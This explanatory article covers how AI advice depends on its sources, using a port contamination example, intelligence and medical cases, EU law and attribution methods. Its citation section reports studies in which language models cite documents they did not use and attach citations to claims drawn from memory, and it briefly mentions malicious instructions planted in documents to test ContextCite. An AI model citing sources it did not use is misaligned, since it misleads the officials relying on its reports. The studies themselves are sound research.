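# Reporting how AI advice depends on its sources

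## What does it mean for AI advice to depend on a source?

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a decision to the person who will make it. It works from sources, which can be documents, datasets, sensors, witnesses, or anything else with an identifiable origin. That person has usually read far less than the adviser, and some of what the adviser read may be mistaken, copied or forged. One proposed remedy is a source-sensitivity report, a statement of how the recommendation would change if someone removed or distrusted particular sources.

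Suppose a port official must decide whether to hold a shipment of food that may be contaminated. One in five such shipments is contaminated, so the probability is 20% before anyone looks at the evidence. The official's AI adviser recommends holding a shipment whenever the probability of contamination is above 50%. For this shipment, the adviser has a laboratory report, A, and two news reports, B and C, all of which point towards contamination.

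### From three sources to one recommendation

An adviser needs to measure how strongly each source supports a hypothesis. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* describes how forensic experts use it to explain the weight of a DNA match. Suppose the laboratory's test comes back positive for 90% of contaminated shipments and 15% of clean ones. A positive result is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 times as probable if the shipment is contaminated, so A has a likelihood ratio of 6. Stories like B and C appear three times as often about contaminated shipments as about clean ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. A source with a ratio of 1 would be useless, since it turns up equally often whether or not the shipment is contaminated.

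Likelihood ratios work on odds rather than on probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Lecture slides from the University of Washington derive the rule that connects the two. Bayes' theorem gives a probability for the hypothesis after the evidence, and another for its negation. Dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves:

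posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A ratio of 6 multiplies the official's starting odds of contamination by six, so someone with different starting odds would reach different final odds. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that contamination is six times as likely as not.

With several sources, the adviser may multiply their ratios together only if the sources are independent in a particular sense. Once the official knows whether the shipment is contaminated, learning what one source reported must give no further clue to what the others reported. If A, B and C meet that condition, the odds are

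0.25 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 13.5

and the probability is 13.5 / 14.5, or 93%. The adviser recommends holding the shipment. (Two newspapers that reprinted one agency story would break the condition, and 93% would be too high.)

A source-sensitivity report for this case might read:

> I recommend holding the shipment. The probability of contamination is 93%, and the port holds shipments when it is above 50%. Removing the laboratory report would lower the probability to 69%, and removing either news report alone would lower it to 82%, so the recommendation would stay the same without any single source. These figures are based on the assumption that the three sources are independent, but nobody has checked whether the two news reports come from the same informant.

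How much a source changes the adviser's confidence doesn't determine whether it changes the recommendation. Losing the laboratory report would lower confidence by 24 percentage points, but the advice would still be to hold. In a closer case, a weak source could move the adviser from 48% to 52% and reverse the advice while hardly changing what anyone ought to believe. A source is decisive if removing it changes the recommendation, and not only the confidence in it. None of the three sources is decisive on its own.

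Whether a source is decisive depends on the source, the other evidence and the probability of contamination above which the port holds a shipment. If that threshold were 75%, the laboratory report would become decisive, though its likelihood ratio would still be 6. The threshold depends on how bad the port considers each kind of mistake. A threshold of 50% suits a port that regards a needless hold and a missed contamination as equally bad. A port that regards a missed contamination as nine times as bad as a needless hold should set its threshold at 10%, and it would hold this shipment before reading any of the evidence.

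The official also can't ignore changes that don't reverse the recommendation. At 69%, it may be worth paying for a second laboratory test before turning the ship around, but at 93% it may not be. A report that listed only reversals would omit such changes.

The arithmetic is easy because the likelihood ratios are given. A language model that reads three documents and writes a paragraph of advice rarely writes out such a calculation. To find out how much each document mattered, an outsider has to experiment, for instance by removing one document, running the model again and comparing the results. This procedure is called leave-one-out.

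### Citation, support and influence

Many advisers already attach citations to their answers, but how a system produces its text determines whether those citations show what its advice depends on.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation, a common design with two parts. A retriever finds documents that look relevant to the question, and a generator, typically a large language model, writes an answer from them, often with citations in the text. At the port, the retriever would find A, B and C, and the model would write the advice.

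Advice can also depend on model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any supplied source. Researchers often call it parametric memory because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. Removing A, B and C would not remove this memory, so the model might call the cargo suspect even with no documents if its training text included stories about an earlier recall by the same exporter.

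So a sentence in the advice may come from a document or from the model's memory, and the reader can't tell which by looking. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing exactly that sentence. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or engaged in what they call post-rationalization, producing the answer from memory and then finding a document that agreed with it.

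A citation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the output. Wallat and colleagues require that the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Ordinary citation checks test only for support.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it helped to produce it. Their discussion of influence was mostly about training data. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to documents given to a model in its prompt, and introduced the term "context attribution" for the task of finding which parts of that text led to a given statement.

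A source can also influence advice without supporting it. This is less obvious than the reverse, and may be more dangerous for an official. Suppose the laboratory report gives the smallest amount of a toxin that the test could detect, and the adviser misreads this as the amount found. The report has then caused the claim of contamination without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that in such a case a search for supporting passages may find nothing, while a search for influential ones would find the passage the adviser misread.

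Wallat and colleagues tested how often a language model cites documents it didn't use to reach its answer. The model was Command R+, which the company Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from the model's own answers, pasted them into other documents and asked the same questions again. When the phrase went into an unrelated document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. When it went into a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the model cited it in 57% of cases. They acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that it assumes the pasted words don't change how the model arrives at its answer.

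Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon. Citations followed the planted words for about 14% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates are well below 57%, though the two studies also differ in model and scoring, not only in the control.

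Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They picked a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, the claim came from the passages; if it kept the original, the claim came from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

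Abbas and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so these percentages may not hold for today's leading models. The underlying problem doesn't depend on model size. They point out that a citation implies both that the passage backs up the sentence and that the model got the sentence from it. By opening the document, a reader can check whether the passage backs up the sentence, but not whether the model used it.

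In the port example, suppose the adviser writes that the cargo is probably contaminated and puts a marker for news report C after the sentence. Anyone can see that C is cited. C supports the sentence if the article reports contamination, which the official can check by reading it. Whether C influenced the sentence depends on the model's processing, and the official can't learn this by reading the article. The model may have reached its conclusion from A and B, or from memory, and picked C because it fitted. C is not decisive, because the adviser would still recommend holding the shipment without it. A decisive source must have had some influence, but it need not support the advice, as the misread laboratory report shows, and the adviser need not have cited it.

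### Two ways to be right about advice

The official makes the decision, so a source-sensitivity report is useful only if it improves that decision. The official can be right by accepting a good recommendation or rejecting a bad one, and wrong by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one.

| | Official follows the advice | Official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | correct adherence | under-reliance |
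| Adviser is wrong | overreliance | corrective override |

Correct adherence means following the adviser when it is right, and corrective override means rejecting its recommendation when it is wrong. Overreliance means following the adviser when it is wrong, which human oversight is supposed to prevent.

Researchers often score people on overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Accuracy combines correct adherence and corrective override, so it can rise while one of them falls. Suppose the adviser is right about 80 of 100 shipments. At present the official follows it on 60 of those 80 and rejects it on 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, which makes 70 correct decisions. The port then tries two new screens. With the first, the official follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations but rejects only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. With the second, the official still follows 60 of the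 80 right recommendations but rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Both screens lead to 75 correct decisions, so their accuracy is the same, even though the first halves the number of errors the official catches.

This problem is worst when the adviser is usually right, because people can then become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows how loosely accuracy is tied to how often people follow advice. If an adviser is right on 7 out of 10 decisions and a person follows it on 7 out of 10, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. With the same adviser, a person whose final accuracy is 70% could have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of the recommendations.

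Effects can also cancel out in real experiments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct with the help of an AI assistant. Some forms of assistance helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was no higher than without them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers look separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) splits its results in the same way.

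Not all studies measure overreliance and under-reliance separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them, while 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured under-reliance. The review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy or agreement with the AI, so the wider literature probably separates these outcomes less often.

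Even the four-way split doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. If an official had already decided to hold the shipment and then reads advice to hold it, that counts as correct adherence. To detect such cases, 20 of the 22 experiments had people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first guess, and that in many real jobs nobody makes an unaided decision before the advice arrives.

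## Who already asks advisers to say which sources matter, and why?

### Intelligence analysis

US intelligence analysts have worked under written rules about describing their sources since 2007. The main one today is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. *Analytic Standards* strongly encourages analysts to add to their reports a source summary statement, which should "explain which sources are most important to key analytic judgments". The office's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, asks that the statement also cover which sources corroborate or contradict each other.

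An analyst can follow both directives without writing a source-sensitivity report, because calling a source important doesn't show whether the judgment would hold without it. ODNI does ask analysts to explain how their judgments would change if an assumption proved wrong. A careful analyst could treat "this informant is honest" as an assumption and explain how the judgment would change if he were lying, but the directive doesn't call for this with every important source.

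One of the failures behind these rules was a report that hid its dependence on a single source. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. It attributed the claim about the plants to several sources. The WMD Commission, the presidential inquiry into the failure, found that nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi, codenamed Curveball, who talked to a foreign intelligence service that wouldn't let American officials question him. He had provided about 100 reports on the plants, while two other informants had provided one each. The estimate also used a report from a fourth informant. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator five months earlier but had never recalled his report. After the invasion, inspectors found no mobile weapons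 plants, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting fabricated.

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they couldn't confirm it. By 2002 they had dropped the caveat, though Curveball was still the main source.

In December 2002 an executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting about Curveball's reliability. He later told the commission he had known that removing Curveball would leave one other human source, "but not much more". This would be the main information in a source-sensitivity report, and the estimate's readers never received it. The commission concluded that a more accurate presentation would have let senior officials see how narrow the evidence was.

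It is less clear that policymakers would have acted differently, since a source-sensitivity report can't help readers who have already decided. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review critics who blame policymakers more than analysts for the failure. One piece of evidence is a CIA manager's email to the only US official who had met Curveball. The official had doubts about him, and the manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

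Rules about describing sources also need people who can tell whether a report meets them. ODNI has a team that grades reports against Directive 203. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had postgraduate students use a simplified version of the team's grading scale on reports about made-up intelligence problems. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means graders agree perfectly and values near 0 mean their scores are unreliable. Agreement was 0.29 among students without training and 0.61 among a second group, who first spent 45 minutes grading an example together. The second figure comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below 0 to 0.89. Even after training, the students disagreed substantially about how well reports described their sources.

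In a larger test, reported in *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues trained 15 graders and had each score 64 reports. The reliability of a single grader's score was 0.37, conventionally considered poor. Averaging three graders' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Some graders complained of "box-ticking", because the scale rewarded a report for including a feature even if the analyst had done it badly. Neither study tested whether reports with high scores reach more accurate conclusions.

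Analysts often attach a confidence level to a judgment as well, but this is a poor substitute for naming the sources the judgment depends on. In an internal paper that ODNI (2024) released, intelligence researchers found that agencies disagreed about what should determine the level, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". A reader who sees "moderate confidence" can't tell whether the judgment depends on ten mediocre sources or one good one.

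### Medical evidence

Medical researchers can calculate what happens to a conclusion without a given source, and they often do. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In the simplest kind, each study gets a weight w equal to one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise studies count for more. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the studies' effects, y:

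pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6, 1 and 2 points in three trials, with standard errors of 1, 1 and 2. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the pooled effect is 7.5 / 2.25 = 3.3 points. A leave-one-out analysis repeats the calculation three times, omitting a different trial each time.

| Trial removed | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
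|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| First | 1.2 | −0.6 to 3.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 3.4 to 7.0 |
| Third | 3.5 | 2.1 to 4.9 |

If a reviewer recommends the drug only when the interval excludes zero, the first trial is decisive and the other two are not.

Retractions show how often such changes happen in practice. When a journal retracts a trial, reviewers who used it learn that they should have left it out. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (*The BMJ*, 2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. They reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews and reran each one without the retracted trials.

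| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A typical meta-analysis in the study contained one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. Meta-analyses with fewer studies were more likely to change when retracted trials were removed. One meta-analysis compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by how many dominant follicles each produced. With all four trials, letrozole produced 0.40 fewer on average, though the interval ran from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more. Without the retracted trial, it produced 0.20 more, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23 more.

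In another of their examples, a review of 19 trials found more nausea with the drug droperidol than with granisetron, but 16 of the trials were retracted, and the other three showed no clear difference. A leave-one-out analysis removes only one trial at a time, so it would not have shown the effect of removing all 16.

These percentages describe meta-analyses that contain a retracted trial, so they don't measure how often an ordinary meta-analysis depends on one study. Other researchers have found smaller and larger effects. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises a 2025 study in which removing retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study in which removal made no significant difference and another in which it altered more than half of 22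 meta-analyses.

Xu and colleagues also traced the most seriously affected reviews into 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents. The recommendations in these documents weren't necessarily wrong. The guideline that cited the droperidol review, for instance, didn't use its result on nausea. But readers rarely learn about the problem from the reviews themselves. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. About 38% of the reviews that Xu and colleagues found were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could have checked.

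Removing whole studies is only one way to test a conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager, in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), asked how few individual observations someone would have to drop to reverse a result. Trying every combination is hopeless, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 observations out of 1,000. Their method estimates the answer instead. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies it to genetics, lays out the steps:

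1. Define a number φ that is negative for the full data and becomes positive when the conclusion changes.
2. Estimate how much φ would rise if each observation were dropped.
3. Rank the observations by this amount, and add up the amounts from the top until φ would pass zero.

The share of observations needed is the measure of robustness. The method is an approximation that works best when this share is small.

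Broderick and colleagues found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign and significance of some estimates, even ones that looked very precise. One example came from a randomized trial of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, in Oregon. This can happen without extreme outliers or a badly chosen statistical model. It also doesn't show that the original conclusion was wrong, because the method looks for the observations whose removal would change the result most. It is more worrying if those observations have something in common, such as all coming from a hospital whose records someone has reason to doubt.

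### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring a what-if explanation in a case about a phone contract. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the agency might do this by telling her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

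That is a counterfactual explanation, which says what change to the input would have produced a different output. The court offered it as one acceptable method but didn't require it. It covers changes to the data, such as a higher income, but not the removal of a source, such as one lender's file. The GDPR separately entitles people to available information about where an organisation got their data, if the data didn't come from them. So the customer could learn where the data came from and how different data would have changed her rating, without learning what her rating would have been if the agency had ignored one lender. The right also belongs to the person the decision is about, while a source-sensitivity report is for the person making the decision.

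The three relevant articles of the EU's AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

- **Article 13** requires the companies that provide these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Instructions describe the system in general, so they can't tell an official which document was decisive in today's case.
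- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, resist the temptation to rely on it automatically, and reject it. The article gives them the power to override a recommendation, but no right to know which sources it depends on.
- **Article 86** gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A decisive source might count as a main element, but the article doesn't mention sources, and the explanation comes after the decision.

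These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter. It is less clear when it will start to apply in practice, because it depends on systems being classified as high-risk under the postponed chapter.

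In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Software that advises doctors is exempt if it meets several conditions, including that a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic and the data behind it in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unusual patient data. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the condition about independent review remains because it is in the statute. A developer can meet that condition by showing the doctor what the recommendation was based on, without calculating what the software would recommend if a laboratory result or a clinical trial were left out. A developer who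 doesn't want to meet it can seek approval for the software as a device.

### Tracing claims to their origins

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a tool that would tell readers much more about sources than any of these rules require. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "provenance tracing", which would let anyone look up the citations, original data and assumptions behind a claim. Software would break documents into claims, follow each one back through its citations, and score the reliability of every link. It would also look for circular citations, where sources end up supporting each other.

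Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects errors to accumulate as language models process each other's work. Full coverage would be expensive, and people would disagree about the reliability scores. A partial system might also be of little use, which makes it hard to start. Forethought therefore suggests building parts that are useful alone. It also suggests that readers could treat unsourced AI output as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to check.

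Unlike a source-sensitivity report, provenance tracing shows where information came from, not how the advice depends on it. At the port, tracing might reveal that news reports B and C both came from one informant. They would then have a shared origin, meaning that they look separate but repeat the same underlying information. The official would still need to work out how this affected the advice. If C added nothing to B, the probability of contamination would fall to 82%, just as it would without C.

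### What the reader may know about a source

The main argument for telling readers which sources matter is that readers may know something about a source that the adviser doesn't. They can use this knowledge only if they realise it is relevant to the advice.

Suppose the port holds shipments when the probability of contamination is above 75%, and the official has heard that the laboratory's equipment failed an inspection last week. The adviser reports a 93% probability and recommends holding the shipment. Because 93% is well above the threshold, the official may not think the failed inspection affects the recommendation. If the adviser adds that the probability would be 69% without the laboratory report, the official knows to order a new test before deciding.

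The same information can also keep the official from overriding the advice needlessly. If the official instead distrusts the newspaper behind report C, the adviser can point out that the probability would still be 82% without that report.

Something like this went wrong with Curveball. In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign intelligence service that was handling Curveball. The division chief said the representative told him that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He passed this on to three offices but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. He said he learned how much depended on Curveball only around the time of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in early 2003. Two of the CIA's most senior operations officials also knew of problems with Curveball,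 but both told the commission that they hadn't known how heavily the agencies relied on him.

This evidence is limited because the officials were recalling events after a public failure, and some of their accounts conflict. The deputy director, for example, denied that the division chief had warned him about a possible fabricator. Also, some analysts who relied on Curveball had heard several of the doubts and still believed him, so telling people that a source matters doesn't settle a disagreement about whether it is reliable.

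One objection to disclosure is that it could endanger a decisive informant or show an adversary which source to forge or discredit. ODNI's rules require analysts to remove sourcing information from reports before public release. An adviser can often reveal how much it depends on a source without identifying the source, as the agencies did in December 2000 when they wrote of "a single source". That would warn a reader that the evidence was thin, but it would be less useful to someone in the division chief's position, who needed to know that the source was Curveball. The usual compromise is to give full details to readers with the right clearance and a shorter version to everyone else. The EU court took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer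 may see.

**Privacy** raises a related problem when the source is a private individual. Suppose an AI adviser recommends dismissing an employee and adds that it would not do so without one colleague's statement. In a small office, the employee may be able to guess who made it. ODNI allows personal information in reports only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, such as assessing how important a piece of intelligence is. By that standard, the manager deciding on the dismissal could see whose statement was decisive, while a wider audience would learn only that the case depended on one witness. The employee may still have a strong claim to know who the witness is, since they may be best placed to show that the witness is wrong.

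The objection from **limited attention** is harder to answer, because it applies even when nothing is secret. Suppose an official knows something damaging about a source in 5 out of 100 cases, and the source is decisive in one of those five. The official must read 100 source-sensitivity reports to change one decision, and people who read warnings that rarely matter may start to skip them. ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. An adviser could also mention only the sources that are decisive or nearly so, and provide the rest on request. A sentence such as "this depends on the laboratory result" takes a few seconds to read, which may be worthwhile if the one bad decision in a hundred is serious enough.

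## How is the effect of removing a source measured?

An adviser should tell the official "this depends on the laboratory result" only if someone has checked that it does. The most direct check is leave-one-out, which has five steps:

1. Fix the question, the model's instructions and the list of sources.
2. Choose what to remove.
3. Remove it and change nothing else.
4. Run the adviser again.
5. Compare the new result with the original.

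The tester needs to keep the rest of the source list fixed because many AI advisers fetch their own documents. If a tester removes a laboratory report and lets the retriever search again, it may fetch a press release about the same laboratory test. The comparison would then show the effect of replacing the report rather than removing it.

The tester can remove a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly removed single sentences, which is useful for finding the relevant passage in a long document. An official who doubts the laboratory needs to know the effect of removing its whole report, because removing one sentence might change nothing if the same figure also appears in a table.

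Testers usually delete the source's text. They can also replace it with a placeholder, but a note such as "laboratory report withheld" might itself make the adviser more cautious.

### Two things to compare

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A tester can therefore keep the original answer and calculate how much less probable it becomes without a given source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score this way. In the notation of Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, it is:

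s_i = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without c_i, X)

X is the question with any instructions, C is the full set of sources, c_i is the source the tester removes, and Y is the original answer. p(Y | C, X) is the probability that the model writes exactly Y when given C and X. With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means that removing the source did not change the probability of the answer, 0.69 means that the probability halved, and 2.3 means that it fell to a tenth. A negative score means that the answer became more probable, which might happen if the source contradicted it.

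The other approach is to have the adviser write a new answer without the source and check whether it still makes the same recommendation. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the adviser wrote, "Hold the shipment, because the laboratory found 40 micrograms of toxin per kilogram." Without the laboratory report, the adviser has no source for the figure of 40, so the probability of that exact sentence might fall from 0.2 to 0.0002. The first approach would then give a score of log 1,000, or 6.9, which is very high. But a new answer might read, "Hold the shipment, because two newspapers report that customers fell ill." The recommendation is the same, so the laboratory report isn't decisive.

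Removing a source can also reverse the advice when the score is small. In a close case, it might lower the probability of the one-word answer "hold" from 0.52 to 0.48, which gives a score of only 0.08.

A tester can reduce the first problem by scoring only part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculate the probability of a selected statement, given everything the model wrote before it. This works well if the adviser gives its recommendation first. If the adviser describes the laboratory's finding and then recommends holding, the description stays in the text after the tester removes the report and still makes "hold" likely.

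Trinh and colleagues argue that probabilities measure a model's confidence in particular words, and that a better test is whether the model can still do the task. They compare its accuracy under four conditions: with all the sources, with none, with only the k sources that a method ranks highest, and with all except those k. From these they calculate two fractions:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

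removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Utility measures whether the top sources are enough on their own, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. Trinh and colleagues used AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, to pick the single most important passage for Llama 3 8B. Utility was 0.25 and removal impact was 0.38, so the passage with the highest score accounted for well under half of what the model gained from its sources. Trinh and colleagues also note that a low score is ambiguous, because the source may be irrelevant or the model may already contain the same information.

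A tester can measure the effect of removing a source by comparing the AI's recommendations with and without it. This matches the definition of a decisive source and, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require a known correct answer, which the official doesn't have. The tester needs to decide in advance what counts as the same recommendation. For example, "Hold until a second test comes back" could count as holding or as a third option, and a tester who decides after seeing the results can choose whichever makes the source look more or less important.

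### Random variation and cost

Most advisers choose their words partly at random, so the same question and sources can lead to different recommendations. Comparing one run with a source to one run without it is therefore nearly useless for measuring the source's effect. Suppose the port's adviser recommends holding the shipment in 18 of 20 runs with all its sources, and in 11 of 20 runs without the laboratory report. If 90% and 55% are the true rates, two runs with all the sources would disagree 18% of the time. A tester who ran the adviser once with the report and once without it would see the advice switch from hold to release about 40% of the time, and would see no change 54% of the time.

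With 20 runs on each side, the difference is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) = 0.13

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.10 to 0.60. The laboratory report very probably makes the adviser more inclined to hold the shipment, but the effect could be modest or huge. The runs also don't settle whether the report is decisive. The adviser still recommended holding in a small majority of runs without it, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from a third to three quarters. In this case it would be more honest to give the official the two counts than to call the source decisive or not. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

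Each additional source requires another set of runs. Testing 40 sources with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs with nothing removed, takes 820 runs. At a minute per run, that is nearly 14 hours of computing, though a tester can do many runs at once.

Forty comparisons also produce false alarms. Even if no source mattered, about two of the 40 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so any source that looks important is worth retesting with new runs. The comparisons all share the same 20 baseline runs, so an unusual baseline would distort them all. Another 80 baseline runs would increase the total number of runs by only about a tenth and make every comparison more precise.

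A tester can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. Trinh and colleagues did this so that others could reproduce their results. But with this setting, a model that would otherwise recommend holding 51% of the time can look the same as one that would recommend it 99% of the time.

Another way to avoid the problem is to score a fixed answer. The model can calculate the probability of an existing answer in one forward pass, processing the text once without generating anything new. Forty sources then need 41 passes instead of 820 complete runs. This explains much of the method's appeal to researchers, though the method doesn't directly measure what the official wants to know.

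### Faster estimates

Even one pass per source takes a lot of computation if the sources are sentences, since a long set of documents can contain thousands. Several methods require less. Nearly all of them estimate the effect on the probability of an answer, so they are best suited to picking out a few sources for a proper rerun.

#### Random removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes many sentences at once. Each trial keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and records the probability p of the original answer. The method then fits a linear model to the results:

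log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if the trial included sentence i and 0 if not, b is a constant, and w_i is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

With fewer trials than sentences, many sets of weights would fit the data. ContextCite uses a fitting technique called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and 32 trials were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the answer. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95%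 of the time.

A ContextCite score estimates the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing. Leave-one-out measures the effect when all the others are still there, which is what the official wants to know. The two agree if the effects of sentences add up, which they often don't when sources overlap.

#### Cached work, groups and smaller models

AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and makes it cheaper to calculate, using three main shortcuts.

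The first is to reuse intermediate results. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the tenth source doesn't affect its processing of the first nine. Storing the results of that processing should halve the work, but in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.

AttriBoT can also test sources in groups. For a document with ten paragraphs, it might remove each paragraph in turn, pick the two that matter most, and test individual sentences only in those. In tests on Wikipedia-based questions, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

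The last shortcut is to use a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one calculates how much each source affects that answer's probability. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.94 between their scores. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. Alternatively, the small model can make a shortlist for the large one to check. A ten-sentence shortlist from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

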